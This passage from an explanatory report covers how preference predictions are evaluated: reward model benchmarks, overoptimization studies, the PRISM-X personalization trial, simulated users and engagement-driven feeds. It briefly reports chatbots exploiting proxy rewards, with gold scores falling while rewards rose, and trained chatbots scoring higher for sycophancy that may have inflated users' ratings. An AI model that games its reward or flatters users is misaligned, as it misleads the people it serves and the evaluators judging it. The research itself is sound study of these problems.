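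Which changes counted as better depended on the observer's own values. In another of their studies, liberals were more likely to see the true self in a change toward liberal values, and conservatives in a change toward conservative ones. For example, if a man is attracted to other men but believes that acting on it is wrong, observers who approve of gay relationships may say that the attraction reflects his true self, while those who disapprove may say that the belief does.

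*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated both studies with 803 Americans. It measured each effect as the share of variation in answers that the effect explained, after setting aside other factors. The preference for good changes was still substantial, but about half as large as in the original (0.20 instead of 0.39). The political effect was much larger (0.35 instead of 0.04). Participants had read that the person was different from them "in almost every way" and preferred different things, so they weren't simply assuming that the person was like them.

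Asking which desires the person herself endorses may not avoid the problem. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, but Knobe argues that her rejection of it isn't what drives their judgments. The problem also isn't limited to the phrase "true self". *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses similar effects on beliefs about what a person values and whether she is happy.

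Evaluators who use outside judgments as ground truth should ask observers for checkable predictions. Asking which film someone will pick on Friday is safer than asking what she really wants to watch. Evaluators should also recruit observers with different values, to see whether their answers about the same person split along the lines of their own politics. If they do, the answers reflect the observers' views rather than the person's preferences.

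### When outside judgment is the best available

Sometimes the person can't answer, as with an unconscious patient, and no record settles what she wanted. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why no method can be fully validated in such cases. If the patient dies, nobody can ask her, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her answer.

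Their own proposal is to train a language model on a patient's writings and other personal data, and to use it to help surrogates decide. As evidence that this could work, they cite a study in which simulations based on interviews predicted people's attitudes with an accuracy of about 85%. This appears to be Park and colleagues' normalized accuracy, in which case the share of answers the simulations got right was lower. Earp and colleagues accept that the proposal needs testing, and suggest two ways to do it:

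- Give people who can still decide some carefully described scenarios, and compare their answers with predictions from relatives, from statistical models and from the proposed system.
- Find people who are about to lose the ability to decide, record their wishes, and check predictions made only from earlier data. Where people recover, ask them again.

The second test is harder to run but closer to the real situation. In either test, the evaluator should report results separately for people with unusual wishes.

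The comparison also assumes that everyone is trying to predict the patient's wishes, but some surrogates aren't. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Five said they would not use a predictor, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Scoring those five against the patient's stated wishes would count a difference in aim as an error in prediction.

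A patient may care about who decides as well as what they decide. She might prefer to leave the decision to her daughter even if a statistical model would predict her wishes more accurately. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest asking people, while they can still answer, whether they would rather rely on a surrogate or a prediction.

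## Testing reward models by labels and by the behaviour they produce

Developers train reward models to score chatbot replies, using ratings that often come from third parties. They use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, a chatbot writes N replies to a prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the developer retrains the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

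When developers say that a reward model agrees with the "ground truth", they can mean any of four things:

- **An annotator's label:** a person compared two replies and picked one.
- **A checkable answer:** a program or a careful reader can establish which reply is correct.
- **A "gold" reward model's choice:** a stronger reward model plays the part of the person.
- **The quality of the outputs that result:** the evaluator puts the reward model to use and grades what the chatbot then writes.

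### Counting correct pairs

Benchmarks for reward models usually consist of prompts with two or more replies and a record of which reply is better. The standard score is

pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the better reply gets the higher score / all pairs

Pairwise accuracy gives every wrong pair the same weight, although some errors do much more damage than others. Suppose a chatbot writes four replies with true quality 4, 3, 2 and 1, which makes six pairs. One reward model swaps only the top two replies, and another swaps only the bottom two. Each gets five of the six pairs right, or 83%. But picking the top-scored reply yields quality 3 with the first model and quality 4 with the second.

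The damage also depends on how many replies the chatbot writes. The table shows the average quality of the chosen reply when the chatbot writes two, three or all four of these replies, with every combination equally likely.

| Reward model | Pairs right | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 6 of 6 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Swaps the top two | 5 of 6 | 3.17 | 3.25 | 3 |
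| Swaps the bottom two | 5 of 6 | 3.17 | 3.75 | 4 |

Both kinds of error are equally harmful with two replies, but swapping the bottom two does no harm with four. The model that swaps the top two does worse with four replies than with two, because the reply it overrates is always among the candidates.

### Labels that someone can check

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built mostly from replies that are right or wrong, because preferences between replies are subjective. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real, previously unpublished chatbot conversations. Most prompts have one good reply and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score.

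| Category | Prompts | How the researchers decided which replies were good |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged each reply separately, and a label counted only if they agreed |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | A majority vote among answers, then a check of every item by hand |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules on when to refuse, and people checked every item |
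| Focus | 495 | The bad replies answered a slightly altered prompt, so they were off-topic |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and checked them by hand |

Some of these labels are less open to dispute than others. Anyone can confirm that a reply avoids the letter u, but people disagree about when a chatbot should refuse a request.

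Reward models that lead the original RewardBench, which used pairs of replies, score at least 20 points lower here. The prompts are harder, but the format also lowers scores. Guessing gets 50% right with pairs and 25% with four replies. A model that ranks the good reply above any given bad one 80% of the time could score anywhere from 40% to 80% when it has to rank the good reply above three bad ones. It would score 80% if its errors on all three fell on the same prompts, and 40% if no two errors fell on the same prompt.

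The overall score is the plain average of the six categories, so one precise-instructions prompt counts about three times as much as one focus prompt. On this measure Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beats QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a dedicated reward model, by 79.5 to 76.7. If every prompt counted equally, QRM-Gemma would win by 83.0 to 80.4, mainly because it scores much higher on the large focus category.

### What annotators' labels contain

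Besides being unstable, annotators' labels reflect whatever led people to pick one reply over another, which may have little to do with quality. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for these influences in seven widely used feedback datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired replies and had a language model describe each difference. They estimated how much each difference changed a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

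| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website where users vote on replies | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, written to train a helpful and harmless assistant | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
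| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

These correlations don't show why annotators preferred some responses to others. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples behind the −34 and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject everywhere, including in replies to people who ask about it.

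The datasets also contradict one another. Making a flippant joke instead of giving advice makes a reply more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and LMArena data, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture can't match the preferences in all of them.

A dataset also can't reveal a preference about something that never differs between the replies annotators compare. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from many different models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four replies with diverse values, so its replies differ more in what they recommend.

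A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on LMArena votes picked the right reply to 8.9% of the safety prompts in RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on 1,000 examples that strongly showed users rejecting a refusal, and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no detectable loss in the other categories.

The original model had learned its labels well, since those users did vote against refusals. Reversing the labels made the reward model worse at predicting such votes but better at meeting the benchmark's safety rules. Whether this improved the model depends on whether the developer claims to predict what users like or to score how a chatbot should behave.

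The votes also determine LMArena's ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ranking with the reversed labels, the ratings of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points. A chatbot rated 50 points above another would be expected to win about 57% of the votes between them.

### From benchmark scores to behavior

In a 2024 paper subtitled "Are we barking up the wrong tree?", Xueru Wen and colleagues questioned whether a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark reliably predicts how well the resulting chatbot behaves. Later studies have found that this depends heavily on how the developer uses the reward model.

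A reward model's accuracy on labels can be strongly correlated with its performance in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 replies to each prompt in seven tests, most of them about math, coding, facts or following instructions. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of the replies they chose. Most of these tests, like the benchmark, have right answers, so the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

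The link between benchmark scores and training results was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to retrain the chatbot Tulu 3 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The chatbot initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised its average to about 60. The researchers reported the best version from each set of training runs, which may have hidden differences in how soon performance began to decline.

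Some reward models with top benchmark scores did badly in reinforcement learning, apparently because they were built from a different model than the chatbot being trained. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, but different teams trained them further in different ways. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve Tulu 3, even when they beat Tulu-based reward models on the benchmark. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top-scoring reward model's training recipe to build one from their own chatbot, instead of using the finished reward model.

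*R-Align* (2026) retrained the chatbot Qwen3-8B separately with each of two reward models that had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The chatbot kept improving on science, coding and general tasks with one reward model, but its performance collapsed with the other. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, so a developer who watched only the rewards would have missed the collapse.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, report a much closer link to training. They tested how well a simple classifier could read qualities such as harmlessness and verbosity from a reward model's internal representations. For each of six qualities, the result correlated above 0.8 with how often the retrained chatbot's replies beat the original's. But they trained all ten reward models with the same recipe, varying only the amount of data and which of two Llama models they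 started from. More data would probably improve both the benchmark result and the chatbot. Choosing among reward models from different teams is harder, and the results from Malik and colleagues are closer to that situation.

### Letting a reward model play the human

Asking people to grade every retrained chatbot is expensive, so researchers often use the scores of a "gold" reward model instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model built by Ouyang and colleagues as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. As they optimized a chatbot harder against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Something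 similar happened in the four-reply example, where the model that swaps the top two did worse when it had more replies to choose from.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far a developer can safely push a chatbot, given the amount of preference data. Their answer is that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

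√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from what it wrote originally (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). While K is smaller than log M, letting the chatbot change more makes a larger gain possible. Beyond that point the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization risks making the replies worse.

The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It also implies that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by a factor of only √2, or about 41%.

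A gold model can label as many replies as needed and does so consistently, which makes such experiments possible. But a reward model that agrees with it may still disagree with people. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with human votes on 376 pairs of replies to everyday prompts. A private model from LMArena picked the reply people preferred 74.2% of the time, and a public one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did so 59.6% of the time. The public model does fairly well on RewardBench 2, scoring 78.4, but that benchmark mostly measures whether replies are correct. The private model was trained on more than five million human preferences, which presumably helped.

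Li, Huang and colleagues then used each reward model to rank 18 chatbots on everyday prompts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.25, so the apparent winners depended heavily on which reward model stood in for human judges. In coding and math, where the researchers also used tests with checkable answers, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.99.

### Why training with an accurate reward model can be slow

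In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can produce very slow progress. The reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training depends on how far apart they are. The argument has five steps:

1. Reinforcement learning makes replies that score above average more likely. In a simple version, the push on a reply equals its probability times the gap between its score and the average score.
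2. If the replies the chatbot is likely to write all get nearly the same score, every push is tiny. Suppose the four replies from earlier are equally likely. With scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the push on the best reply is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. With scores of 2.53, 2.51, 2.49 and 2.47, it is 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075, which is 50 times smaller. Both sets of scores rank every pair correctly.
3. A small push could still grow quickly once training is under way. Razin and colleagues show that it doesn't, because the terms that govern its growth are also small when the scores barely vary.
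4. The time needed to improve the replies by a given amount is therefore at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. The limit applies to the true quality of the replies as well as to the reward model's own scores.
5. Squeezing the scores together leaves their order unchanged, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and arbitrarily low variance. A much less accurate one can produce faster progress if it gives a far higher score to one good reply that the chatbot already writes fairly often.

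Multiplying all the scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale to make the comparison fair. But rescaling doesn't help if a reward model separates good essays from gibberish by a wide margin and gives nearly the same score to all the essays this chatbot writes. The same reward model might separate another chatbot's replies well. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that lineage mattered.

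To test the theory, Razin and colleagues retrained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with a reward model called ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own replies correctly. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores, which left it 100% accurate but with the lowest variance of all. Training with it raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than ArmoRM's own scores.

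After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on Pythia's replies. A combined measure of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, one designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a less accurate proxy, the gold score leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment, the reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every chatbot tested. Its own scores rose the most during training, but it was inaccurate, and the gold scores did not rise to match. In best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

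#### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that some scoring errors do no harm and others speed up training. Errors about replies that the chatbot almost never writes have little effect, because training pushes on a reply in proportion to its probability. Most errors that leave a reply's score below the starting average also have little effect, since training will usually make that reply less likely anyway.

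A reward model's errors about mediocre replies can help training. Suppose a chatbot writes an excellent reply (quality 4) 1% of the time, a decent one (quality 3) 49% of the time and a poor one (quality 1) 50% of the time, for an average of 2.01. The push that training gives a reply is its probability times the gap between its score and the average. With accurate scores, the push is 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.49 for the decent reply and 0.01 × 1.99 = 0.02 for the excellent one, so the chatbot mostly learns to write decent replies and may then keep writing them for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the decent reply as 1, the average falls to 1.03, the push on the excellent reply rises to 0.03, and the decent reply becomes slightly less likely.

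A developer who stops training early might still prefer the accurate scores because they improve the average reply sooner. Shang and colleagues used their theory to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the retrained chatbot's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could be weak.

### A benchmark for personal preferences

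The benchmarks so far treat a reply as better or worse for everyone. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. A reward model is correct if it scores the first reply higher.

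In the main test, the reward models got no information about the user, yet most were right 60% to 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes often overlap with what anyone would want, such as practical advice. The replies also differed somewhat in general quality. On questions about society, human raters gave the preferred replies 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate model tested, perhaps partly because it was judging its own writing.

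The researchers then tested whether a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well it works in use. They used each of six reward models to choose among 16 replies from a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and to retrain that chatbot with PPO. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored from 0 to 1 how well the resulting replies covered what the user wanted. Before retraining, the chatbot averaged 0.14.

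| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judge's scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for retraining. Two alternative benchmarks, built from Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena) and PRISM, had correlations of 0.14 or less. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a chatbot.

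That is much too strong for six reward models. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy figure rests on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area. This makes each figure precise, but the comparison still covers only six reward models.

The result also depends heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, which was the least accurate on the benchmark but came second in both practical tests. Without it, the correlations would rise to 0.70 and 0.90.

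Retraining with Skywork 3B or InternLM2 20B left the chatbot worse than before. Over-optimization is a likely cause, because the researchers had turned off the usual penalty for moving far from the original chatbot. Results might differ in a more typical setup.

The judge's scores may also be unreliable. The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs, but the replies in those pairs were designed to differ sharply, and 16 attempts by one small chatbot are probably much harder to tell apart. The users themselves never rated the replies, although they do in some of the tests in the next section.

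## Scoring one method against several targets at once

Most of the studies so far compared several methods against one target. Scoring the same methods against different targets shows how much the results depend on what the evaluator measured.

### Does training on a person's own ratings help?

Two years after rating chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset, 530 people from 52 countries came back for *PRISM-X*. They compared four chatbots without knowing which was which:

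- **Original:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta.
- **Pooled:** the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- **Personal:** the same again, plus a short code for each participant that the system had learned from her own ratings.
- **Prompted:** an untrained Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

Each participant wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of four chatbots, and picked a favorite. She then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said the most she would pay for a weekly subscription to each. She did this four times, on different topics. The software also recorded how much she wrote to each chatbot and which one she answered first.

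Both trained chatbots clearly beat the original. The pooled one gained 4.3 rating points and the personal one 5.8, while the prompted one lost 3.6. It is much less clear whether the personal chatbot beat the pooled one. The table shows its lead on each measure, with approximate 95% confidence intervals. The last column adjusts for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Lead of personal over pooled | 95% interval | p | Corrected p |
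|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 12% higher odds | 0% to 25% | .045 | .054 |
| Ranked best | 6% higher odds | −5% to 18% | .31 | .31 |
| Rating | 1.46 points | 0.1 to 2.8 | .031 | .035 |
| Willingness to pay | $0.10 a week | $0.00 to $0.19 | .043 | .052 |
| Messages sent | 0.06 per conversation | 0.01 to 0.12 | .034 | .121 |
| Characters typed | 7 per conversation | 0 to 14 | .040 | .121 |
| Answered first | 8% higher odds | −5% to 21% | .24 | .36 |

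Only the ratings in the last column show a statistically significant advantage at the 5% level. But all seven differences are in the same direction, and the intervals for first choice and final ranking overlap so much that the two results are compatible. These results therefore don't establish that ratings capture something the other measures miss.

The correction itself creates some of the apparent disagreement. Ratings and messages sent had almost the same p-value before it (.031 and .034) but very different ones after it. The correction used here is more lenient when other comparisons in the same batch give clear results, and the ratings batch had plenty of those because people rated the prompted chatbot far below both trained ones. That is part of why the personal chatbot's lead over the pooled one remained significant in the ratings.

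The rating result also depends on how errors are handled. Technical faults sometimes gave participants an error message instead of a reply, most often with the pooled chatbot. The researchers statistically adjusted for these errors to get the personal chatbot's lead of 1.46 points. The lead was about 0.7 points when they instead dropped every set of four conversations that contained an error, and 0.4 when they dropped every participant who had seen one. The lead in first choices stayed at 12% to 13% under both exclusions. In the final rankings, the personal chatbot had an estimated 51% chance of beating the pooled one in any given comparison. Its advantage is therefore small on every measure and could be zero.

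### When words and behavior point to different favorites

Two explicit measures, such as a rating and a ranking, agreed on the best chatbot about two-thirds of the time. An explicit measure and a behavioral one agreed only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People rated the pooled chatbot 7.9 points higher than the prompted one but sent the two almost exactly the same number of messages.

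This could mean that people's behavior reveals a different preference from the one they report. But noise alone could produce the same figures. Suppose everyone has one favorite, explicit measures identify it 80% of the time, behavior identifies it 40% of the time, and errors fall evenly on the other three chatbots. Then

agreement of two explicit measures = 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)² = 65%

agreement of explicit and behavioral = 0.8 × 0.4 + 3 × (0.2/3) × (0.6/3) = 36%

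Both results match what the researchers found, although in this example people have only one preference. Behavior was probably a poor signal in their study, since the researchers asked participants to talk to every chatbot enough to form an opinion. People may also write more to a chatbot that has misunderstood them.

Willingness to pay falls somewhere between what people say and what they do. Nobody paid, but the instructions described a real purchase, and the researchers explained only at the end that they couldn't provide subscriptions. Participants may therefore have answered more carefully than in an ordinary survey.

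### What the ratings rewarded

Length explains much of the trained chatbots' success. Their opening replies were 71 characters longer on average, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the pooled chatbot's advantage over the original in first choices from 31% higher odds to 2%, and the personal chatbot's from 46% to 14%. In the final rankings, after the same adjustment, both trained chatbots had 19% higher odds than the original.

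Whether to adjust for length depends on why people prefer longer replies. If they find longer replies more useful, the adjustment removes part of what they like. If they take length as a sign of quality without reading closely, the adjusted figure is the better guide.

Flattery is harder to defend. A language model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement, unearned praise and avoiding disagreement. The trained chatbots scored half a point higher than the others. Among conversations of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. If flattery caused the higher ratings, it raised the trained chatbots' ratings by about 1.1 points, almost as much as the whole gap between personal and pooled. Being specific accounted for about twice as much, so people were rewarding substance too.

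All seven measures come from the same session, which lasted 52 minutes on average, so they can't detect regret that develops later. For example, a person might enjoy flattering advice during the session and regret it after relying on it.

### Simulated users: right about the group, wrong about the person

Developers often test personalized chatbots on simulated users because real ones are expensive. To see what this misses, *PRISM-X* had the language model GPT-4o play each participant, based on her demographics, values and description of what she wanted from AI. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots after reading the participant's four conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

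The researchers used the rankings to estimate each chatbot's overall popularity. The estimates from simulated and real users had a correlation of 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second, but each correlation is based on only four chatbots, two of which were well ahead of the others. The first version also put the pooled chatbot above the personal one, the reverse of the human order, so a developer relying on it to decide which of those two to release would have chosen the less popular one.

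Simulated users did much worse at identifying a particular person's favorite:

| Prediction of a person's top-ranked chatbot | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always name the personal chatbot | about 31% |
| Simulated user who held its own conversations | 32% |
| Simulated user who read the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings | 69% |

The 69% compares a participant's ranking with the ratings she gave in the same sitting, when she could easily remember her ranking. The researchers treat it as a human ceiling, but it isn't a retest, so it can't be used to work out the noise ceiling. It does show that the participants' answers contained a lot of information that the simulations failed to predict.

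Like the film assessors described earlier, simulated users predict the group's preferences better than individuals' preferences because some of their errors cancel. GPT-4o strongly favored whichever chatbot it saw first. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. Human participants only slightly favored the last one. The researchers had shuffled the order, so the bias helped every chatbot equally and barely affected the overall ranking. But for any one participant, the predicted favorite often depended on the order.

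### Votes that are right one by one and wrong together

Governments and cities use online platforms where thousands of people propose ideas and vote on one another's proposals. Nobody can read every proposal, so some platforms use statistical methods to estimate the missing votes. The results, which include these estimates, can then shape what officials believe the public wants.

*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tested preference inference methods on four new consultations and ten older ones. The new consultations together had nearly 90,000 participants, more than a million votes and 22 languages. The paper evaluated whether each method predicted hidden votes and whether the completed results kept the original pattern of agreement and conflict.

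An invented example shows how these can differ. Of 100 people whose votes on a proposal are missing, 60 would support it and 40 would oppose it.

| | Supporters identified | Opponents identified | Votes right | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 57 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 75 | 79% |
| Method B | 42 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 64 | 60% |

Method A predicts votes better, but nearly all its errors count opponents as supporters, so a divisive proposal looks popular. Method B makes more errors, but 18 go in each direction and cancel out.

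Lequeu and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the success rates for supporting and opposing votes, so that a method couldn't do well by always predicting the more common vote. They compared this with three measures of the overall pattern:

- **Plausible approval:** the share of proposals whose approval rate, after the missing votes are filled in, stays within the 95% confidence interval from the votes people actually cast.
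- **Consensus distortion:** the error in a proposal's approval rate among whichever group the method gets most wrong, averaged over proposals.
- **Community stability:** whether people who voted alike still form the same clusters afterward.

Accuracy explained 5% of the variation in plausible approval, 13% of the variation in consensus distortion across political groups, and 14% of the variation in community stability. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and proposals, ranked fifth on plausible approval and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. No method kept 95% of approval rates plausible in any consultation. The method with the least consensus distortion was still wrong by an average of 21.7 percentage points for the worst-affected group.

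That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. Two of the three consultations with data on political groups had only about six votes per proposal, and the researchers tested on 15% of the votes. With so few test votes, one wrong prediction can greatly change a group's approval rate. The measure of plausible approval assumes that people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't. If supporters were more likely to vote, a method that correctly inferred more opposition among everyone else could fail the test.

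These problems affect how bad the distortion looks, but accuracy still can't substitute for measuring it. A platform that recommends proposals to individual participants needs accurate individual predictions, while one that tells a minister which proposals have broad support needs accurate approval rates and should test for those directly.

### Engagement and stated wishes

Social media companies have a huge amount of data on what people do and much less on what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why data on what people do can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare such a company to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been unable to stop eating them and hoped someone would take the bowl away.

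In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self while she still wants more.
- *W* is what she could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful self wants another.
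- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

If she opens the app at all, the averages are

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session she wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when each item takes up her time without benefiting her.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and nothing hooks her. She views five items and gains 5 units. The company then tries two changes, each of which doubles the length of her visits:

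| | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes look equally successful to a company that measures only the length of visits. The first doubles her benefit and the second reduces it to zero. If the content were any harder to put down, she would be better off never opening the app, and in the model she would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company changes only how hard its content is to put down, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

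In the model, the thoughtful self's preferences count as the person's real ones. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would object, because they deny that people have an inner rational self. Even with this assumption, the problem of interpretation remains, because the length of a visit doesn't show whether the user is glad she stayed.

#### Asking about each post

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

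Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. The algorithm's lead nearly disappeared when judged by users' stated preferences. Users valued its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than chronological ones overall, and they valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Its political tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier.

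Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A feed can therefore match users' stated wishes and still do little to help people hear from their political opponents, which a society may want. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have included opponents whom users were happy to hear from.

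#### Which behavior counts

Behavior doesn't give a single answer either. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured the values, such as tradition or caring for others, of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to go against users' values, with an average correlation of −0.15.

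What the algorithm counts as engagement may explain this. The table shows how closely people's own values matched those in the posts they responded to.

| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts correlate fairly well with people's stated values, but replies barely do. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. These correlations are based on only 961 responses from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

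If this explanation is right, the problem isn't always weak self-control. Someone who replies to a post to argue with it may be acting deliberately, and the algorithm's designer would be wrong to treat the reply as a request for more. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking people, about posts they had replied to, whether they were glad to have seen the post and whether they were glad to have replied.

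### How to read a disagreement

When a method does well on one target and badly on another, an evaluator should check three things in order, since an earlier check can make the later ones unnecessary.

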